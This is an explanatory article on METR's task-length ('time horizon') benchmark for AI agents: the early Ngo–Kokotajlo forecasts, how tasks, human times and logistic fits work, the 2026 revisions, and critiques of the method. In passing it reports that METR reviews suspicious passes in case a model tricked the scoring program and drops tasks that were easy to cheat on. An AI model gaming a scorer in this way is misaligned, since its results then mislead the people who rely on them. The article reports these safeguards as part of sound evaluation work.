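Byrnes also thought that the kind of work a person does matters more than how long it takes. He once spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, would behave. By the end he could immediately list the consequences of a design change. He thought language models would never be able to do such work without new algorithms, but might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month. Ngo disagreed about the book. He expected AI to write a passable summary soon but not to match an expert's until much later,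 because a good reader spends the month building up ideas about the book, much as Byrnes did with the lidar.

### Two curves that start out alike

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also worked at OpenAI at the time, asked Ngo how long it would take before AI could work coherently over several days. Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He counted a day as 10,000 seconds, started from one second and guessed that the time AI could work coherently would grow tenfold every year and a half (doubling about every 5.4 months), which put the date six or seven years away. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He wrote out both forecasts in seconds, but the figures for Ngo are Kokotajlo's guess at what Ngo would say.

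| Year | Ngo | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | infinity |
| 2028 | 2,500 | – |
| 2029 | 10,000 | – |

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for the acceleration. He thought AI that was very good at 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to do much longer ones. He also thought it would automate much of AI research, so the next improvement would come sooner. The first reason restates his disagreement with Cotra. He put the computation for transformative AI at around 10^29 operations and thought her view implied something like 10^36, because she expected much more training on long tasks.

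The numbers in the table look far too low beside METR's five hours (18,000 seconds) for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 because Kokotajlo meant systems that can do nearly all intellectual tasks of a given length, a much higher bar than METR's. The growth rates are easier to compare. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about five minutes, so the horizon grew about 60-fold in 32 months. Ngo's rate of tenfold every year and a half gives about the same growth over that period.

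This doesn't settle the argument in Ngo's favor, because the same data fit both forecasts. From 2023 to 2025, Ngo's column rises 25-fold and Kokotajlo's 20-fold. Alexander also sees signs of acceleration, with the time-horizon trend steepening around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But one invention could explain a single steepening, and Kokotajlo's curve requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

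The two forecasts diverge in 2026, when Ngo's rises fourfold and Kokotajlo's twentyfold. From a starting point of five hours, the time horizon would reach 20 working hours by the end of the year on Ngo's forecast and 100 on Kokotajlo's, though METR's tasks may not be able to measure the larger figure. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet. He warned in the same exchange that the two views wouldn't diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late", so anyone who waits for that before preparing may have little time left.

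## METR's task-length benchmark of 2025

When Ngo and Kokotajlo exchanged forecasts in 2023, nobody had measured how long a task AI could complete, so both started from guesses. METR published a measurement in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of describing AI by human time, but they made it much easier to apply by replacing "most cognitive tasks" with 170 tasks that a program could score and setting a pass mark for each task instead of requiring AI to beat most experts.

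### Three sets of tasks

The shortest tasks take people between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote 66 of these and called the set SWAA (software atomic actions), because each is a single step in a programmer's work. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to have a password in it, and the answer is credentials.txt. METR needed tasks this easy to measure early language models, because GPT-3 failed all the longer ones and METR assumed that the weaker GPT-2 would too.

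Another 97 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take between a minute and 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the solver gets sample data in two formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a program that applies them.

The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) and are machine-learning research projects of eight hours each. In one, METR has scrambled the table that a language model uses to turn words into numbers, and the solver has to restore as much of the model's ability to predict text as possible.

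The three sets don't cover all lengths equally well. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, so METR can't measure time horizons between 15 seconds and 4 minutes very precisely.

### Why a task must not split

METR does not count a thousand hour-long mathematics problems as one long task. The same applies to any work that divides easily into independent pieces, such as searching ten million words of text for one sentence.

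Without this rule, anyone could make a benchmark look harder by joining short tasks together. Suppose a "1,000-hour task" consists of 1,000 separate hour-long mathematics problems. A model that solves each problem 99.9% of the time would get them all right only about 37% of the time, while a model that solves each one 99.99% of the time would do so about 90% of the time. The result would depend entirely on the model's error rate on hour-long problems. It wouldn't show whether the model could keep track of a long project, where each step depends on what happened earlier.

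The rule is a matter of degree, since many jobs can be only partly divided. Several translators can divide a novel by chapter, but first they must agree on names and tone. The rule also means that a job can take years of labor without being a very long task. If Ngo was right that teams can almost always divide projects of more than a year, there may be few tasks much longer than that.

### The people who set the times

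METR's baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench were contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and generally had the same instructions and tools. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible, paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

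For RE-Bench, baseliners could instead use AI tools and had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on it. For SWAA, where a delay of a few seconds would have badly skewed the measurement, METR staff answered the questions on a web page that stopped the timer as soon as they chose an answer.

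A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, which predicted the models' results better than the ordinary average. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. On AXRP, Rein gave several reasons for ignoring the failures, including that METR sometimes gave a task to someone who had never used the software it required, and that the bonuses made it sensible for people to abandon a hard task for one they were more likely to finish. Rein said that with more attempts METR could have used methods from medical statistics that can account for someone who quit after three hours but might have succeeded in five.

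Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, counting their failures, and got about an hour and a half, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. They think this figure is too low because the baseliners had an incentive to quit. Still, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is a stricter standard than it sounds, since METR's paid professionals didn't reach it either.

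For 21 of the HCAST tasks METR had no usable human times, so its researchers estimated them.

### Fitting the curve

METR connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. The model attempts every task about eight times (six in METR's more recent tests), because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. METR also has people review suspicious passes, in case the model tricked the scoring program.

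METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human completion time of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t / h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

This is a logistic curve, a flattened S, plotted against the logarithm of human time. Kwa and colleagues write it in the equivalent form σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Because of the logarithm, going from 10 minutes to 20 reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 4 hours to 8.

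METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Some tasks are variations on a theme, such as crosswords of different sizes. To keep one theme from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of n similar ones a weight of 1/√n, so 16 crosswords count as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

The time horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two values:

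p time horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the part in the first brackets is 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### A worked example with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. These two figures are enough to recover the slope:

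25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = log 4 / log (137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is 3.5 times the 50% time horizon. Raising 3.5 to the power 0.815 gives 2.78, so GPT-5's estimated chance of success is 1 / 3.78, or about 26%. The same calculation gives its chances at other lengths:

| Human completion time | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
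| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

So GPT-5 could do some eight-hour tasks and failed some ten-minute ones. If the slope β had been 2, the 50% time horizon would have been the same, but the 80% time horizon would have been 69 minutes and the chance of completing an eight-hour task would have been less than 8%. The steeper curve would be better for someone who needs dependable help with one-hour tasks.

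The figures are imprecise. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety report published with the model, gives a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to four and a half hours for the 50% time horizon. For the 80% time horizon, tdko gives 8 to 65 minutes.

The formula also gives GPT-5 a 99% time horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish figures at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR points out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the curve overestimates how often models succeed at very easy tasks, which they sometimes fail for no obvious reason.

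### What a two-hour time horizon looks like task by task

A model can have a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks because it has an even chance on each one or because it always solves the same half. GPT-5 was between these extremes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

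If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have passed all six attempts on only one task in 64. So tasks that take humans the same time differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI, and a user can't tell from human time alone which kind of task they have. Running the model again often helps with a task it sometimes solves, but wastes money on one it never solves. METR examined GPT-5's failures and found at least seven tasks that the model never solved because of real limits to its abilities rather than faults in the test.

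### The results in 2025

The final version of the paper covers 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the models' time horizons lie close to a straight line, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

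Rein said the first version of METR's graph, from December 2024, used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of about four months. METR then added older models to see how far back the pattern went. By September 2025 the four-month rate had predicted new models better than the seven-month one, but Rein called it "pretty sketchy" to fit two trends to 10 or 15 points.

Kwa and colleagues trust the rate of growth more than any one model's time horizon, because errors in choosing tasks affect all models in a similar way. If METR had picked tasks that were unusually easy for AI, so that every time horizon came out twice as long as it should, the doubling time would not change. Each model would appear about seven months ahead of where it really was.

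The researchers also read samples of failed attempts to find out what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 got stuck repeating an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too soon, though the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed. More than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what an expert would have charged, assuming a wage of about $144 an hour.

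METR uses these measurements to judge danger as well as progress. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, partly because its time horizon fit the existing trend.

### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's original set. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, introduced a larger set, TH1.1, and the original set became TH1. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, for a total of 228. It also changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

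The new tasks made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold.

METR retested 14 unchanged models on the new tasks, and time horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. The original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose by 55% to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% to 320. The improvement from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was therefore about 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones.

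METR changed its testing software at the same time but found that this had little effect. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it chose them by whether they passed quality checks, without a strict rule for what the whole set should represent. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is weak evidence of stability because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

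In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (Fithian and ErnestScribbler, 2026) has since proposed other ways to calculate time horizons.

A bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks again. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. It added longer tasks with TH2 in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

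### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and Kwa and colleagues tried to find out how much this matters. They listed 16 features that make real work messy and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The features include a limited supply of something the solver needs (such as guesses), an environment that changes while the solver is thinking, an opponent who exploits mistakes, and the lack of any way to check an answer before submitting it.

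The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks even after allowing for length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that human time did not explain. But models improved at about the same pace on messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

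This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least up to a score of 8. It's much weaker evidence about messier work. A research paper with a score of 12 is almost 9 points messier than the average task. If each point lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, the rate would be about 70 percentage points lower, but METR had no tasks in that range to test whether the pattern continues. The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because METR chose features that it expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time. The scores may therefore exaggerate the effect of messiness and may fit later models poorly.

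One experiment shows how hard it is to guess what will make a task difficult for AI. One HCAST task is to find a fact in the "AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. METR made a messier version by giving the folders and files meaningless names and no longer saying which report to look for. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%.

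In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document uses the name "ARA report", and then guessed. Without the name, o1 searched more broadly, so the change made the task easier for it even though the task became more than twice as long on METR's scale. This is only one task, and a better model might not make o1's mistake.

### METR's own code changes

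For a test closer to real work, METR gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five recent problems from its own software, including the program that crashed when it tried to save a chart. None of the models could have seen the solutions in training. Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's work. A change they could accept immediately got 1 point, one with small blemishes got 0.75, one that needed corrections first got 0.25, and one that was fundamentally wrong got 0.

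Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This range comes from only four comparisons, and in one of them the contractor's work scored just 0.25.

The results allow a rough test of whether maintainers' or contractors' times better predict AI performance. The chart problem took a maintainer five minutes, and so did adding simple comments to ten files. On METR's main tasks o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, so if maintainers' times were the right measure, it should usually have managed both. It averaged 0.875 on the chart problem and zero on the comments. The contractors took 81 and 93 minutes, and one good result and one failure are unsurprising on tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a time horizon probably corresponds better to the labor of low-context workers, though five problems are too few to establish this firmly.

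Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one had to find out what a program called DVC was. The models knew the tools but struggled to understand how the project fitted together. Contractors' times may therefore become a worse guide to how hard tasks are for models if models get better at learning their way around a project.

The choice of whose time to use can also change how fast progress appears to be. METR repeated its calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for which other people had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need to fix each one. The time horizon on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period.

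METR had contractors try six of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes, but they took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two were estimated to take one to four hours, which was about right. If estimates are too low mainly for easy tasks, weak models get time horizons that are too short, which makes later progress look faster than it was. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had one of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

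A time horizon also doesn't include the time it takes to grade solutions. For METR's own code changes, maintainers needed about three and a half minutes to assess each solution and mostly agreed with one another. Contractors needed eight minutes and agreed much less. A maintainer who could fix a fault in five minutes would therefore save only about a minute and a half by giving it to a model, even if the model always succeeded.

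## How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

METR's method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues checked this by comparing each task's human completion time with the average success rate of the models they tested. The average success rate fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, and human time accounted for 83% of the variation in success rate between tasks.

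The very short tasks contribute a lot to that figure. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post of December 2025 by the user shash42, one reader repeated the calculation without the tasks of under half a minute. The slope hardly changed, but human time explained only 51% of the variation in difficulty for AI among the remaining tasks, which take people between a minute and a day. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a five-hour task is harder for AI than a five-minute one, but it doesn't predict well which of two one-hour tasks a model will fail.

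Even within software, human time does not always predict difficulty for AI. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark from paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. But price did not correlate with the models' success rate. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he still didn't know why.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

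METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped this assumption and re-analyzed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a curve made of short smooth pieces joined end to end, so that it could be steep in one range and flat in another. They required only that the curve never go down, so a longer task never counts as easier on average.

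They combined the spline with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. If even good students miss a question, it is probably hard, and a student who answers hard questions is probably good. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × θ

In this formula, p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. A task's difficulty has three parts: the difficulty the spline predicts from its human time, an adjustment shared by similar tasks, and a remainder specific to that task.

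Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Correcting for this matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons METR had put at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the corrected estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the corrected estimates are close to METR's.

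One possible cause of the flat stretch is that METR's baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions. A 12-minute task may differ from a 4-minute one mainly in how much there is to read, and extra reading is hardly an obstacle for a language model.

A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both versions of their curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual AI models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. *BRIDGE* (2026), which also used item-response theory, found that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The two results conflict less than they seem, because a relationship can be nearly straight overall and still have a flat stretch.

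Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities (α) without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected time horizons did. METR's chart therefore represents the models' ability at these tasks well, but the hours on its axis are misleading in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend.

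### Errors in the stopwatch

The time people take to complete the same task varies a lot. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry compared the times of people who had completed the same task and found that 80% were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When METR's researchers had to estimate a task's length, 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four.

The longest tasks rely most on such estimates, since METR had timed successful attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* casts particular doubt on the figures for the contributor's own task, because METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. It also argues that averaging only successes would give a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 100 hours about the same recorded length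 as one that takes 1 to 10. This is presumably because almost nobody who needs 60 hours stays to finish.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results, treating the human times as uncertain and allowing for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The confidence intervals of the time horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

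An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time, and an error confined to long tasks has a limited effect if the period measured is long enough. On TH1.1, the time horizon grew 91-fold in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 4.9 months. If Opus 4.5's time horizon were half as long, the growth would be 46-fold and the doubling time 5.8 months.

The same error matters more over shorter periods. In his January note, Kwa credited a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it systematically misjudges long tasks. ErnestScribbler also lacked the data to test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was.

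Random errors can also bias the result. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times and extrapolating back to no noise. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. He couldn't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. Since counting failures pushes time horizons up by a similar amount, the known errors don't show whether METR's figures are too high or too low.

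Failed attempts also allow a direct comparison with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than METR's baseliners do. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But the 1.9-month figure is much less reliable than METR's own, because some baseliners quit when another task paid better, and because the figure depends on where two shallow success-rate curves cross, which changes a lot when either curve shifts slightly.

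### Ord's half-life model

A 50% time horizon is a single point on the curve of success rate against task length, so predicting a model's success on longer or shorter tasks requires an assumption about the curve's shape. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*

Suppose a task is a long series of steps, and one bad mistake at any step ruins it. If the risk of such a mistake is the same in every minute of the task, measured in human time, success declines the way a radioactive substance decays. An agent with an even chance of getting through the first hour also has an even chance of getting through the second, so it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. With a half-life of h, the formula is:

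chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

For GPT-5, with a half-life of 137 minutes, this gives very different predictions from METR's logistic curve:

| Human completion time | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 1% | 17% |

The half-life model also implies that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one, which would be 44 minutes for GPT-5. METR's figure was 25 minutes, and across the models in its 2025 paper, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. Those figures come from logistic fits, so they aren't a neutral test of the half-life model, but they suggest that success declines more gradually than it would under a constant risk of failure.

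One reason could be that tasks of the same length carry different risks. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent, and the other half had one of 10 hours, the agent would complete 59% of one-hour tasks. A single constant risk that matched this figure would predict 1.5% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would actually complete 29% of them, nearly all of the easier kind. Real agents show differences like this. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

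Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* compared writing software to working on a house, where progress depends on making improvements more often than breaking things. Ord's assumption fits ordinary debugging less well than it fits jobs where one error, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, is final.

A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last, allows the risk of failure to rise or fall as the work goes on. Barry found that it predicted METR's held-out data about as well as the logistic curve did. A Weibull curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons gives the model a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The logistic curve's estimate of 26% is therefore uncertain, but Ord's estimate of 9% is probably too low for tasks like METR's.

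Because time horizons come from a fitted logistic curve, a model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The original curve had to stay shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, it became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

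The meaning of an 80% time horizon is also disputed. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss distinguished two measures. The first is how long a task of average difficulty for its length can be before the model's chance of success drops below 80%. The second is the same limit for a task picked at random from those of a given length, and it is shorter because a few very hard tasks lower the overall chance of success. Moss thought that METR roughly computed the first, but a METR researcher replied in the comments on the post that METR's method is closer to the second. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's figures were 110 minutes for the first measure and 5 minutes for the second, and METR's was 42 minutes. Someone choosing which jobs to give a model needs the second measure,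 because they rarely know in advance whether a job is unusually hard.

### The 16-hour ceiling

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. By 2026 few such tasks were left, and TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Of the set's 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

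A few tasks can change a result a lot in this range. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five machine-learning research projects still in the set. When Barry left out the published tasks, most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on four of the five research projects. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry saw the high scores as a sign of how noisy the measure had become rather than of cheating.

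The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but that takes a lot of work. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post about the benchmark, METR spent several researcher-years on an incomplete set of human times for its existing tasks. The commenter expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. They also expected the results to become less meaningful, because most work that takes 16 hours or more is not self-contained.

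Cotra, who had joined METR by then, questioned whether human time would still measure difficulty for tasks that long, because a team can often split a month's work into parts. She cited Cunningham's proposal to measure instead how long a large team would need, so a project that takes one person a year but a large team two weeks would count as a two-week task.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November 2026, but that doesn't ensure that difficulty rises evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian had warned the month before that the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours. If it flattened, a small improvement could take a model from two-day tasks to two-week ones.

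### Who was timed, and how many

Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that METR's human times were too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. METR found many of its baseliners through its employees' professional contacts and used about three successful attempts per task. It also paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Only the fastest person on each task received a speed bonus, so most people couldn't count on it.

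Witkin is right that these times don't represent people in general. Kwa, in a note for METR, concedes that top engineers would be faster, and that different conventions for measuring human time could change time horizons by more than a quarter. But Kwa considers the rate of growth the important result, and a uniform error in the human times doesn't affect that rate.

Witkin replied to this defense that the errors may not be uniform. True specialists might do long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners but short ones only slightly faster, in which case the real growth is slower than measured. If specialists were ten times as fast on the tasks at Opus 4.5's limit and no faster on those at GPT-4's, the growth between the two models would be 9-fold. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be 10 months instead of 4.9.

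The evidence for such a pattern is weak. Witkin cites the METR maintainers who were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, but one of the largest gaps was on a repair that took a maintainer only five minutes, so specialists' advantage is not confined to long tasks. Witkin also objects that METR never calculated confidence intervals for the human times, and expects them to be enormous. But when ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the models' time horizons, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%. That calculation can't correct for choosing the wrong people, however. If the baseliners on harder tasks were stronger, which hasn't been tested, growth would look too slow, the opposite of Witkin's concern.

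METR's defenders point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a comment at Transformer, which ran the article, Witkin replied that those benchmarks have the same faults, since many use guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models for all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a company could raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks, but its time horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all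 of the roughly six two-to-four-hour tasks. Most of those were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model for them.

In his note, which answers critics in general, Kwa grants much of this. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that the small number of long tasks was becoming a problem. He also acknowledged that companies can train models on anything a program can score, which makes it hard to build long tasks without overestimating how well models do real work. This criticism is more serious than the complaints about pay, because better human times wouldn't fix it. If companies train hardest on the kinds of task that METR measures, the trend may be accurate for those tasks but too fast for everything else.

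Shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend was almost built into the method, since the trend could be reproduced from each model's overall score without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give the same trend because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' overall scores have risen steadily. From one second to 30 hours is about 17 doublings, so if tasks were evenly spread, each 6-percentage-point rise in the overall score would double the time horizon. The time horizon therefore adds little information to the overall score. But the method doesn't guarantee steady growth, since scores could have stalled or jumped.

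### A scale without equal steps

If the time horizon is largely a score converted into hours, it is unclear whether the horizon or the score shows how fast AI is improving. Gregory Lewis, in one of the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that neither does, because no measure of AI capability has equal steps. A rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but a student who raises an exam mark from 40% to 50% may have improved more or less than one who goes from 80% to 90%, and we can't tell which from the marks.

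Lewis argues that two conversions separate a measurement from what people care about. The first goes from the score to the skill the test measures, such as solving self-contained software tasks, and the second goes from that skill to capability in general. If a higher score usually means more skill, and more skill usually means more capability, the scores will put models in roughly the right order. But comparing the size of two improvements requires both conversions to be almost exact.

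How large an AI advance appears depends on whether time horizons are compared in hours or in doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from a little over 5 for Opus 4.5. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it was only a little more than one doubling, after about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

Item-response theory doesn't solve the problem. Its ability scale has even steps only because statisticians assume a particular curve between ability and success. They could stretch parts of the scale, adjust the curve to match and get exactly the same predictions. The choice of tasks also affects the apparent pace of AI progress. Kwa wrote that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two.

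Lewis's argument defeats claims that AI capability as such is growing exponentially, or that one model was twice as big a leap as another. It also weakens claims that progress has accelerated when the only evidence is a shorter doubling time, since the later doublings may have been easier. It doesn't affect the finding that models can do much longer software tasks than they could in 2023, or the ranking of models whose time horizons are far apart. Each hour is also the same amount of human labor, whether or not it is an equal step in AI capability, so people can still use hours to describe how long a task a model can take over. But Kwa cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate.

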